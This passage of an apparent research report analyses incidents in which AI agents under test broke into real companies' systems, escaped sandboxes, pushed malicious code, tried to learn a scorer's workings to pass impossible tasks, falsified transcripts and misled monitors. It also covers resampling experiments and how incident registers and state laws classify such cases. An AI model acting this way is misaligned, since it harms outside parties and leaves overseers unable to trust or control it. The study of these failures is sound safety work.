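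OpenAI's records settled whether a malicious user was behind the intrusion, because they contained the task OpenAI had given the models. The choice of data might have offered a clue, since test answers are of little use to an extortionist, but a rival developer or a government might want them. An intruder looking for test answers may also collect many passwords along the way.

A victim therefore has to treat an accident as an attack at first, which means shutting the intruder out, replacing its own credentials and perhaps calling the police. If it later learns that the intrusion came from a test, it can ask the developer for a list of everything the models took, and it has less reason to expect a ransom demand.

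Other victims saw less. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had entered, and the two it reached had not noticed the activity. Those affected by the January incident could not have heard about it from Anthropic before August, more than six months after some or all of it took place. The open-source maintainer in AISI's case did notice something, but it looked like several people arguing for a piece of bad code, so a victim can mistake an accident for a coordinated effort.

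### How the classifications changed

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said the distinction was not perfectly sharp. It used "operational failure" to mean a fault in how people had set up and monitored the test. Its prompts had said there was no internet access, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. This comes close to calling the break-ins mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the models did not know the fact that made their actions harmful.

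The July report already contained evidence against this reading. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real, so a belief that it was in a simulation could not explain why it carried on. Anthropic's explanation was that the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise. The report attributes this reasoning to two of the four runs in one passage, and to every run in which the model recognised a real system and kept going in another. Anthropic also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, "regardless of what it believed about its environment".

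In September, Anthropic revised its judgment and described two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that in July it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Since then, it had studied the transcripts more thoroughly, examined the models' internal activity, and run experiments that changed the evidence the models saw.

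Neither the main events nor anyone's intentions had changed between the two reports, but Anthropic had lost confidence in the models' stated beliefs, on which the July classification depended. In July it considered Opus 4.7 the worst case because of the damage to the victim, but by September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had ignored strong evidence that its environment was real. The harm an agent causes is thus a poor guide to how misaligned it is, since harm also depends on whose systems the agent happens to reach and how well they are protected.

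Anthropic kept part of the operational explanation. It still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated, and it found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The models' conduct explains why the break-ins went so far once the open connection had made them possible. Under the 2019 division between misuse and accident, the incidents were accidents in both reports, but under the DeepMind scheme they moved from something close to mistakes towards misalignment.

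AISI's assessment moved in the same direction. In August it called the evidence about the agent's beliefs mixed, but in October AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. The technical study behind that account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its victims were simulated. It found similar results in other developers' models, so the problem was not confined to Anthropic's training.

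The evidence of misalignment in the OpenAI case comes partly from outsiders. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators give examples of agents that wrote that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still reasoned their way into joining. A mistaken belief that they had permission cannot excuse these agents.

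OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. On either account, the models were trying to cheat on a test, and Hugging Face's interests did not deter them.

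People at OpenAI had also missed chances to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The models' misalignment and the company's lack of caution both contributed to the accident.

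Investigators of such cases rely heavily on the agents' own records, which are not always reliable. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report. These limitations cast little doubt on the central finding that hundreds of agents took part, but they make the details of the agents' motives less certain.

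METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October of a different document, based solely on that document. The September reclassification therefore still relies on Anthropic's own analysis. The reclassification is more credible than the July judgment in one respect, because Anthropic was correcting a conclusion that had favoured its models.

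## Experiments that change what the model is told

GTG-1002's cover story and the mistaken prompts in Anthropic's tests both made attacks look harmless. These false accounts caused the attacks only if the model would have stopped on learning the truth. A transcript can't show whether the model would have stopped, because it records only what the model did with the information it had.

The answer also helps distinguish a mistake from misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define them. Researchers can look for the answer by changing the facts in a recorded session and rerunning the model.

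### Resampling, step by step

Anthropic used this method, resampling, in its September 2026 assessment of its own test incidents. One experiment used the session, about 1,880 actions long, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the PyPI registry. The researchers restarted the model at action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the package, with the same task and history as in the original session.

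The researchers then made versions of the record that differed in the last output the model had received. One version contained signs of the real internet, such as details of genuine security certificates. Another contained signs of a simulation, such as fake certificates, and a baseline version had neither. The researchers ran the model from each version for five turns and repeated this many times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Another Claude model wrote the replies to its commands, so nothing it did in these runs reached a real system. An automated grader recorded whether the model being tested had acted outside the test environment.

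Signs of the real internet raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 noted that its target might be real from about 11 per cent, in the baseline runs, to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, whichever evidence it was given. In one run it wrote that the registry looked either real or very completely simulated, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

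The researchers next added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It could therefore act on the fact that the host was real, but only when that fact was unmistakable. Weaker evidence had removed much of its confidence that it was in a simulation without changing its conduct, so its claim to be in one does not explain why it carried on.

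A restarted model inherits its earlier actions, however, and may continue partly because it has already begun. Anthropic tested this by inserting a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the message came immediately before its next decision, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the message, and in 40 per cent after three turns. Without the message it never stopped. The researchers found the same "momentum effect" in the other two incidents they studied in depth. If this effect is general, a warning at the start of a session that lasts for hours may have little effect by the end. An agent well into an intrusion may also give little weight to the first sign that a cover story is false.

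### When permission mattered

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company it attacked was real, so further evidence of this was unlikely to stop it. Anthropic therefore also varied the evidence about whether the model had permission to attack. It restarted the model at points in the attack with different additions to the record.

| Addition to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action against the company |
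|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 mostly held back once it had a sign that the attack was unauthorised, so its assumption of permission was part of the cause. Yet its reasoning questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. As in a mistake, the model lacked a fact, but it could have worked that fact out by asking itself one more question.

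This experiment also bears on cover stories. The message that stopped Opus 4.7 completely came from the user, and a criminal would not send such a message. In a misuse case, the contradicting evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a notice on the victim's system, so 23 per cent is the more relevant figure. Even that may be too low, because nobody had told Opus 4.7 that the real company had agreed to the attack, whereas GTG-1002's operators said outright that their work was authorised.

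The internal research model was the only one that had stopped after recognising a real victim. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in 5.5 per cent of runs. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the victim company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they added to its reasoning a statement that the target was real. Knowing that the target was real would have been enough to make the model stop, but it seldom drew that conclusion from the evidence.

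The 5.5 per cent figure is more worrying if the model's decisions depend on each other. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping within 400 actions. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

A much simpler change also worked. The researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of finding that its practice target had gone. The option was less effective once the model was debating whether the internet was real. From that point, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of runs.

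### Stated belief and conduct

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet when it saw that evidence without the rest of the session. Anthropic showed each output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions.

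The researchers also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged that it might be in as many as 88 per cent of its answers soon after it decided to publish the package, in about 15 per cent by action 250, and in close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 per cent of the time.

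These contradictions mean some answers cannot have been honest reports of a settled belief, but they do not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity detected a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation. Those tools sometimes produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

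Järviniemi and colleagues, at AISI, examined the same gap using their own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. They edited the summary that the agent had written when its session grew too long to keep in full. They changed its word for the agent's targets from "personas" to "people", then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They gave the model each edited summary and either let it resume the task in a simulation or asked it direct questions.

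Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparation for an attack as continuing, so not all of these runs ended in a harmful act.

This result looks worse than Anthropic's, where a single clear line kept the model from publishing its package by the original route. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put the line directly before a decision the model had not yet made. The clarifications in the AISI summary came after the model had already acted against the maintainer, and they were part of a long document that still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model had to reconcile contradictory instructions. Järviniemi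 and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would normally state the scope in the main instructions, where the model might give it more weight.

In the researchers' main comparison, six of the seven models, including two from OpenAI, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all Anthropic's.

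Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It frequently inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes cited the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it had been released in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

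The experiments help show what Shah and colleagues' wide reading of "knowingly" means in practice. Mythos 5 could identify the evidence in isolation and state the harm when asked, but neither ability determined what it did during the task. It would be misleading to call its conduct a mistake just because its reasoning kept mentioning a simulation.

### Running the whole scenario again

Resampling starts from a session that has already gone wrong, so it cannot measure how often a model would reach that point. Both groups therefore built simulated tests that did not rely on one recorded session. Anthropic gave models exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. A separate test used coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing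 its sandbox or breaking out of it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
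| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |

Mythos 5 has the highest figure in each column, though an older model missing from the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to leave its sandbox in 70 per cent of runs. The absolute rates are much less certain than the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors. Opus 5 has 31 per cent in Anthropic's column and 1 per cent in AISI's, partly because Anthropic counted several kinds of act and the AISI column covers only the last stage of an attack. In the AISI scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs but attempted delivery in 8 per cent. Anthropic also used an automated auditor, a model that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and this probably raised the rates.

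A model's reason for stopping also matters, since one that stops because it cannot create an account may go further once it has one. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

The difficulty with all these tests is that a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. In every run of Anthropic's replication where a model did severe harm, it had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but said that the people were bots or actors. The incidents showed that the models could not reliably tell simulations from reality, so a model that misbehaves only when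 it believes it is in a simulation could still do harm outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

The newer models may have the opposite problem, because a model that suspects researchers are testing its alignment may behave better than it otherwise would. In 2 per cent of the AISI runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, and later Anthropic models raised it much more often. The fall from 60 per cent to about 1 per cent or less could reflect better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both.

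GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret. In 89 per cent of the AISI runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a separate AISI study, found that the model often attacked after reasoning about the scope of its task, and sometimes concluded that an out-of-scope attack was allowed. Those results come from ten scenarios that the researchers chose because the model had misbehaved most in them.

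### What the developer alone can test

Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Its staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one. After the incidents, it compared Mythos 5 with a new version trained from the same midpoint with a broader set of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out, though it did not find one definite cause for the model's behaviour.

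If this is right, a human choice made the misalignment worse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test would point to engineers at the developer as well as to those who left the internet connection open. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they lacked the information to check. According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

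The AISI study is valuable because a different organisation found the same pattern in a different incident. It is not wholly independent, since AISI and Anthropic worked closely and shared their findings. The AISI team also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulated scenarios and classify the results. Anthropic relied heavily on automated graders too, and says comparisons between versions of a transcript are more trustworthy than any single rate.

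### Openly harmful requests and harmful shortcuts

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 standard tests of how agents behave when someone asks for harm, or when harm is a convenient way to finish a job. The AgentHarm test, published in 2025, gives an agent tools and an openly harmful task. GPT-4o completed about half of these tasks when simply asked, and 73 per cent when the researchers added a standard text designed to overcome refusals.

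AgentHarm tasks make the user's purpose visible, so the test measures a model's willingness to help someone who plainly means harm. It is therefore relevant to the ransom notes Claude wrote for GTG-2002, but much less relevant to the break-ins, when Claude may have known only the cover story, or to GTG-1002's sub-agents.

ODCV-Bench, also from 2025, examines agents that break ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a performance target. Li and colleagues report that leading models sometimes recognised that they were violating a constraint and continued. This resembles the test incidents, where the models harmed strangers in pursuing a legitimate task. For the misuse cases, such a test can provide evidence about the means an agent chooses, but not about whether it would have accepted the operator's goal.

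Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks covering direct misuse, instructions hidden in outside material, and misaligned pursuit of a goal. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that they measure separate traits, but the result gives no support for treating a good score on harmful requests as evidence that a model will avoid accidents, or the reverse.

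Short tests may also miss what happens in a long intrusion. Li and colleagues cite a study in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once a model's working text exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments). They also warn that when an agent summarises a long session, the summary can drop a safety instruction. An agent could therefore behave differently in an extortion attack that runs through several such summaries than in a benchmark task with the same request.

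The experiments by Anthropic and AISI concern the test incidents, not GTG-1002 or GTG-2002. A similar experiment on GTG-1002, the espionage campaign, would restart Claude just before a break-in and replace the claim of permission with the truth, or add signs that the claim was false. Whether Claude then stopped would show whether the attack depended on the lie. The rates from Mythos 5 cannot replace that experiment, because GTG-1002 used models from 2025 with different training.

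### Would the safeguards have stopped the incidents?

Testers had run the models without the usual safeguards, so Anthropic applied several of those safeguards to the records of the three main incidents. Its cyber classifiers, built to stop users from harming others, would have blocked all three. They triggered almost at once because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the researchers scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each session, many before the model had reached the public internet. The classifiers would therefore have blocked the legitimate part of the exercise too.

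This kind of filter responds to conduct that looks like an attack, so it can stop an agent whether or not its user means harm. But the replay is weaker evidence about misuse, because nobody in these records was trying to avoid detection. A classifier that catches an undisguised hacking exercise might miss some of the small tasks that GTG-1002 split its attacks into.

Claude Code's auto mode is an automated filter for risky actions, meant to stop an agent from doing something its user would not want. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's during their incidents, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The research model's session looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed. In limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried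 a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again.

Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the after-the-fact monitor, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Hiding the research model's reasoning would not have helped, because the monitor caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When shown only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged nothing.

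## How incident registers and laws classify the cases

Several organisations keep public registers of harm involving AI, and legislators have begun to write rules for the most capable models. Both have to classify the attacks and the test incidents, usually from news reports and company statements, without the kind of experiments that led Anthropic to revise its judgment.

### Who acted, with what intent, and when

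In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere sort 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier lists using three causal fields. "Entity" records whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that causes the risk. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one code per field, and every field includes an "other" option.

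The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, automatically classifies its entries using the same fields. The entry for the espionage campaign, *Incident 1263*, and the entry that includes the extortion operation are both coded as human, intentional and post-deployment.

These codes are reasonable, since people wanted the break-ins and chose most of the targets. But the entity field records who made the decision or took the action, and GTG-1002's agent created a hidden account on a victim's system before the operator's final approval. "Other" would describe that better. Slattery and colleagues now define it to include risks that arise "from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", and they put 21 per cent of their coded risks there. The database's definition lists only causes that are ambiguous or are neither human nor AI, and 8 of 988 incidents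 have this code.

The intent field has a different problem. Its definition does not specify whose goal counts. The database lists 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as caused by humans. Even if all of those 281 and all eight incidents with the cause "other" were intentional, at least 127 must be listed as both intentional and caused by AI. Most of these are presumably cases such as deepfakes, where a person wanted the harm but the classifier recorded the AI as the cause. GTG-1002 could have received the same pair of codes.

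The classifier also put the two 2025 operations under different types of harm, with the extortion case under cyberattacks and the espionage campaign (GTG-1002) under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Spying is a form of surveillance, but anyone who counts AI-enabled cyberattacks by the cyberattack label will miss the espionage campaign.

The test incidents are harder to classify. In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed no MIT codes for *Incident 1627* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, or for *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face intrusion. For the Opus 4.7 case, MIT's definitions support at least two answers in every field.

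| Field | One defensible code | Another defensible code |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: the model chose to attack the company | Human: staff left the test connected to the internet |
| Intent | Unintentional: the testers did not expect a real break-in | Intentional: the model was trying to break in |
| Timing | Pre-deployment: only testers were using the system | Post-deployment, if customers already had the same model |

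A coder has to choose one combination of labels and so leave out part of what happened. "AI" and "unintentional" would make the case look like an ordinary malfunction. "AI" and "intentional" would make it look like a hostile machine, although Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond its task. "Human" and "unintentional" would place the fault with the testers.

Coders can agree on a classification that is wrong. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a final answer for each. On the causal fields, all eight language models tested matched those final answers more often than the experts had initially matched each other. But only two of the ten incidents came from the malicious-use category, so the study barely tested attacks that a person orders and a model carries out.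 The MIT AI Risk Repository team suggests that a future version could score how relevant each category is instead of requiring a single choice.

Until that happens, the codes could hide that people are delegating more of the work to AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that, by the tracker's coding, the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of all incidents, so the trend probably reflects deepfakes more than agents. But if coders continue to file attacks like GTG-1002 under "human", the human share could keep rising even as people do less of the work.

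### What the database counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database's rules are more flexible than the MIT fields. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes misuse, failure and security as "analytical aids rather than mutually exclusive record types". An editor can therefore treat GTG-1002 both as misuse by the operators and as a failure, because Claude invented credentials. The security category covers attacks that exploit an AI system, such as GTG-50020's hijacking of an AI company's sandbox.

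An event qualifies only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause, and nobody has to have intended the harm. Editors also name a developer, who built the system, and a deployer, who operated or authorised it. In the GTG-1002 entry, Anthropic is the developer and the Chinese group is the deployer. In the Opus 4.7 entry, Anthropic is both, and Irregular is also a deployer. In the Hugging Face entry, OpenAI is the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties.

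A test can count as a deployment in one part of an entry and as pre-deployment in another because the definitions differ. The AI Incident Database describes the MIT timing field in terms of use by end users "rather than just by developers", whereas Atherton and McGregor define the deployer as anyone who operated the system in the real-world setting.

Atherton and McGregor normally exclude model errors that stay inside a test. If Anthropic's test machines had been offline, Opus 4.7 could have attacked an imitation of the company in exactly the same way, and the database would have had no incident to record. The entries therefore measure harm outside tests, not how often models behave badly.

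A near miss can qualify if an outsider prevented the harm, but usually not if the system's own safeguard worked as designed. The British test in which a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code would probably qualify. A developer with better filters may therefore appear in fewer entries than other developers, even if its models attempt the same acts.

The number of entries is also a poor basis for comparing misuse with accidents. The AI Incident Database combines three unrelated schemes from Anthropic's August 2025 report in one entry, but it has four entries for the company's test incidents. Counting entries would give one case of misuse and four accidents, while counting the schemes separately would give three cases of misuse and the same four accidents. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guidance allows editors to treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the actors, tools,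 targets and objective are the same, but the three schemes don't meet that condition.

### Misuse and malfunction in the OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and classifies them automatically. Its entries include an AI-generated explanation of why an event counts as an incident, and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Either the use or the malfunction of an AI system can qualify, so an entry does not need to specify which one was involved, although the explanations often do.

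The main explanation in the OECD's entry on GTG-1002, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), is that hackers "misused" Claude. The same reasoning would make GTG-2002 misuse too. The GTG-1002 entry also has a separate explanation for each news article, and these vary. The one for an article in the Korean newspaper Chosun attributes the harm to "misuse and malfunction (hallucinations)". It correctly identifies two kinds of problem but is wrong to attribute harm to the hallucinations, which mostly hindered the attackers.

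The monitor is less consistent about the Anthropic test incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) states that the system's "use" led directly to the harm. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* gives the cause as a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". People misconfigured those environments, so the second description attributes a human error to the AI system. It also omits the models' conduct, which was Anthropic's main concern by September.

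The Hugging Face intrusion also has more than one entry. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gives the cause as a "malfunction during testing", while its *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives it as "malfunction and unauthorized use". "Unauthorized use" normally suggests that someone used the system without permission, but OpenAI was running its own test, and the unauthorised part was the models' access to Hugging Face.

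Because of these differences, a researcher searching the explanations for "malfunction" would find GTG-1002 and miss one of the entries on Anthropic's tests. The monitor is more useful for finding coverage of an event than for counting events by cause.

### Sorting harm by the operator's intent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of harm begun by agents. It first divides the harm into intentional and unintentional, according to whether the operator wanted it, and so avoids the question of who acted. It then sorts intentional harm by target (computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources or other AI systems) and unintentional harm by where the failure arose (in the agent, in the operator's set-up or in outside material that redirected the agent).

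This division is meant to help victims trace an agent to the account that runs it. An investigator puts distinctive material, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company hosting the model then searches its logs for it. A random code is enough if the operator meant no harm, because that operator has no reason to filter it out. But a malicious operator may rewrite everything the agent reads, so the canary has to be information the agent needs for its task.

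The first division is easy to apply to the main cases. Both 2025 operations were intentional. GTG-1002 belongs under attacks on systems. GTG-2002 also attacked systems, but it used blackmail too, which Chocron and colleagues list under attacks on individuals. The Anthropic incidents were unintentional. The operator's set-up failed because the machines were online, and the agent failed because Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

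The second division loses information about malicious cases because it has a category for failures in the agent only when the harm is unintentional. At the Monterrey water utility, Claude picked out and pursued an industrial control server that the attacker had apparently not thought of targeting. Under this taxonomy, that choice is just part of an intentional attack on systems. If an innocent user's agent had made the same choice, Chocron and colleagues would have asked whether it had adopted a harmful intermediate goal.

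GTG-50020's attack on the AI company's sandbox could count both as unintentional harm, because the company's own system followed planted instructions, and as an intentional attack on an AI system, if the group used its own agents to plant them. Chocron and colleagues accept that the outsider is the immediate cause in such cases, but they still trace the harm to the operator's account.

Tracing has a similar limit when attackers steal API keys. Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator holds the account, but the hacktivist GTG-50029 used other people's keys, so a search would have led to an innocent customer. Hugging Face, which did not know who was behind the agent, would also have needed a canary that a malicious operator could not easily filter out.

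### Human oversight in California and New York law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives intent a smaller role. Large developers must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

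The model must also have done one of three things in the incident. The first is giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

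The 2025 operations happened before the act took effect, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. Even if all 17 of GTG-2002's targets had paid $500,000, the top of its usual range, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. The table shows how the wording on oversight would apply to four cases if the damage and computing thresholds were ignored.

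| Conduct | Did the operator intend harm? | Human oversight | Covered by the oversight wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's break-ins | Yes | Operators approved key stages | Probably not |
| GTG-2002's extortion | Yes | The operator steered the agent but had apparently turned off confirmations | Uncertain |
| GTG-20006's scheduled copying of files | Yes | Nobody was present when it ran | Probably |
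| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | No | Anthropic found it later, by searching its records | Probably |

Whether this part of the act covers a case therefore depends on oversight, not intent. It probably covers GTG-20006's scheduled theft but not GTG-1002, though both were misuse. It probably also covers Opus 4.7's attack, which nobody wanted.

How the act classifies a case depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which it does not define. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* quotes a statement from Anthropic that the espionage campaign was executed "without substantial human intervention". That resembles the statutory phrase but is weaker, because the California wording also requires that meaningful oversight and supervision be absent, and an operator can oversee an attack while intervening very little.

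GTG-1002's operators could presumably have stopped the next stage of the attack by refusing to approve it, so their approvals were meaningful in that sense. The approvals were less meaningful if the operators gave them after only a quick look. A court would probably find oversight if it asked whether a person could have stopped the attack, but it might not if it asked whether that person understood what they were approving.

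Under this wording, a billion-dollar cyberattack might not count as a catastrophic risk if a person approved each stage, although the same attack run on a timer would. The legislature probably chose the wording because it was concerned with models acting on their own, and because existing criminal law already covers people who direct attacks. But the act regulates developers, who may need to prevent both kinds of attack.

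The OpenAI incident could also fall under the wording on evading control, because the models got out of an isolated environment. Anthropic's incidents fit less well, since its test machines were already connected to the internet.

Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. One type requires no physical damage. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts during a hacking test. Those falsifications may qualify, although they were small. The agent in the British test deceived an outside maintainer, not its developer, so that deception would not qualify.

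New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely adopts California's definitions, so GTG-1002 would probably fall outside its oversight wording too. The main differences are procedural. From January 2027, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer to separating misuse from accidents. The events it required developers to report included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under that wording, the break-ins that GTG-1002 approved would have been at a user's request, but the attacks on real companies during tests would not. Claude's choice of the control server in Monterrey would have been hard to classify, because the attacker had requested a broad attack but not that target.

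### Liability for unintended acts and the European exemption

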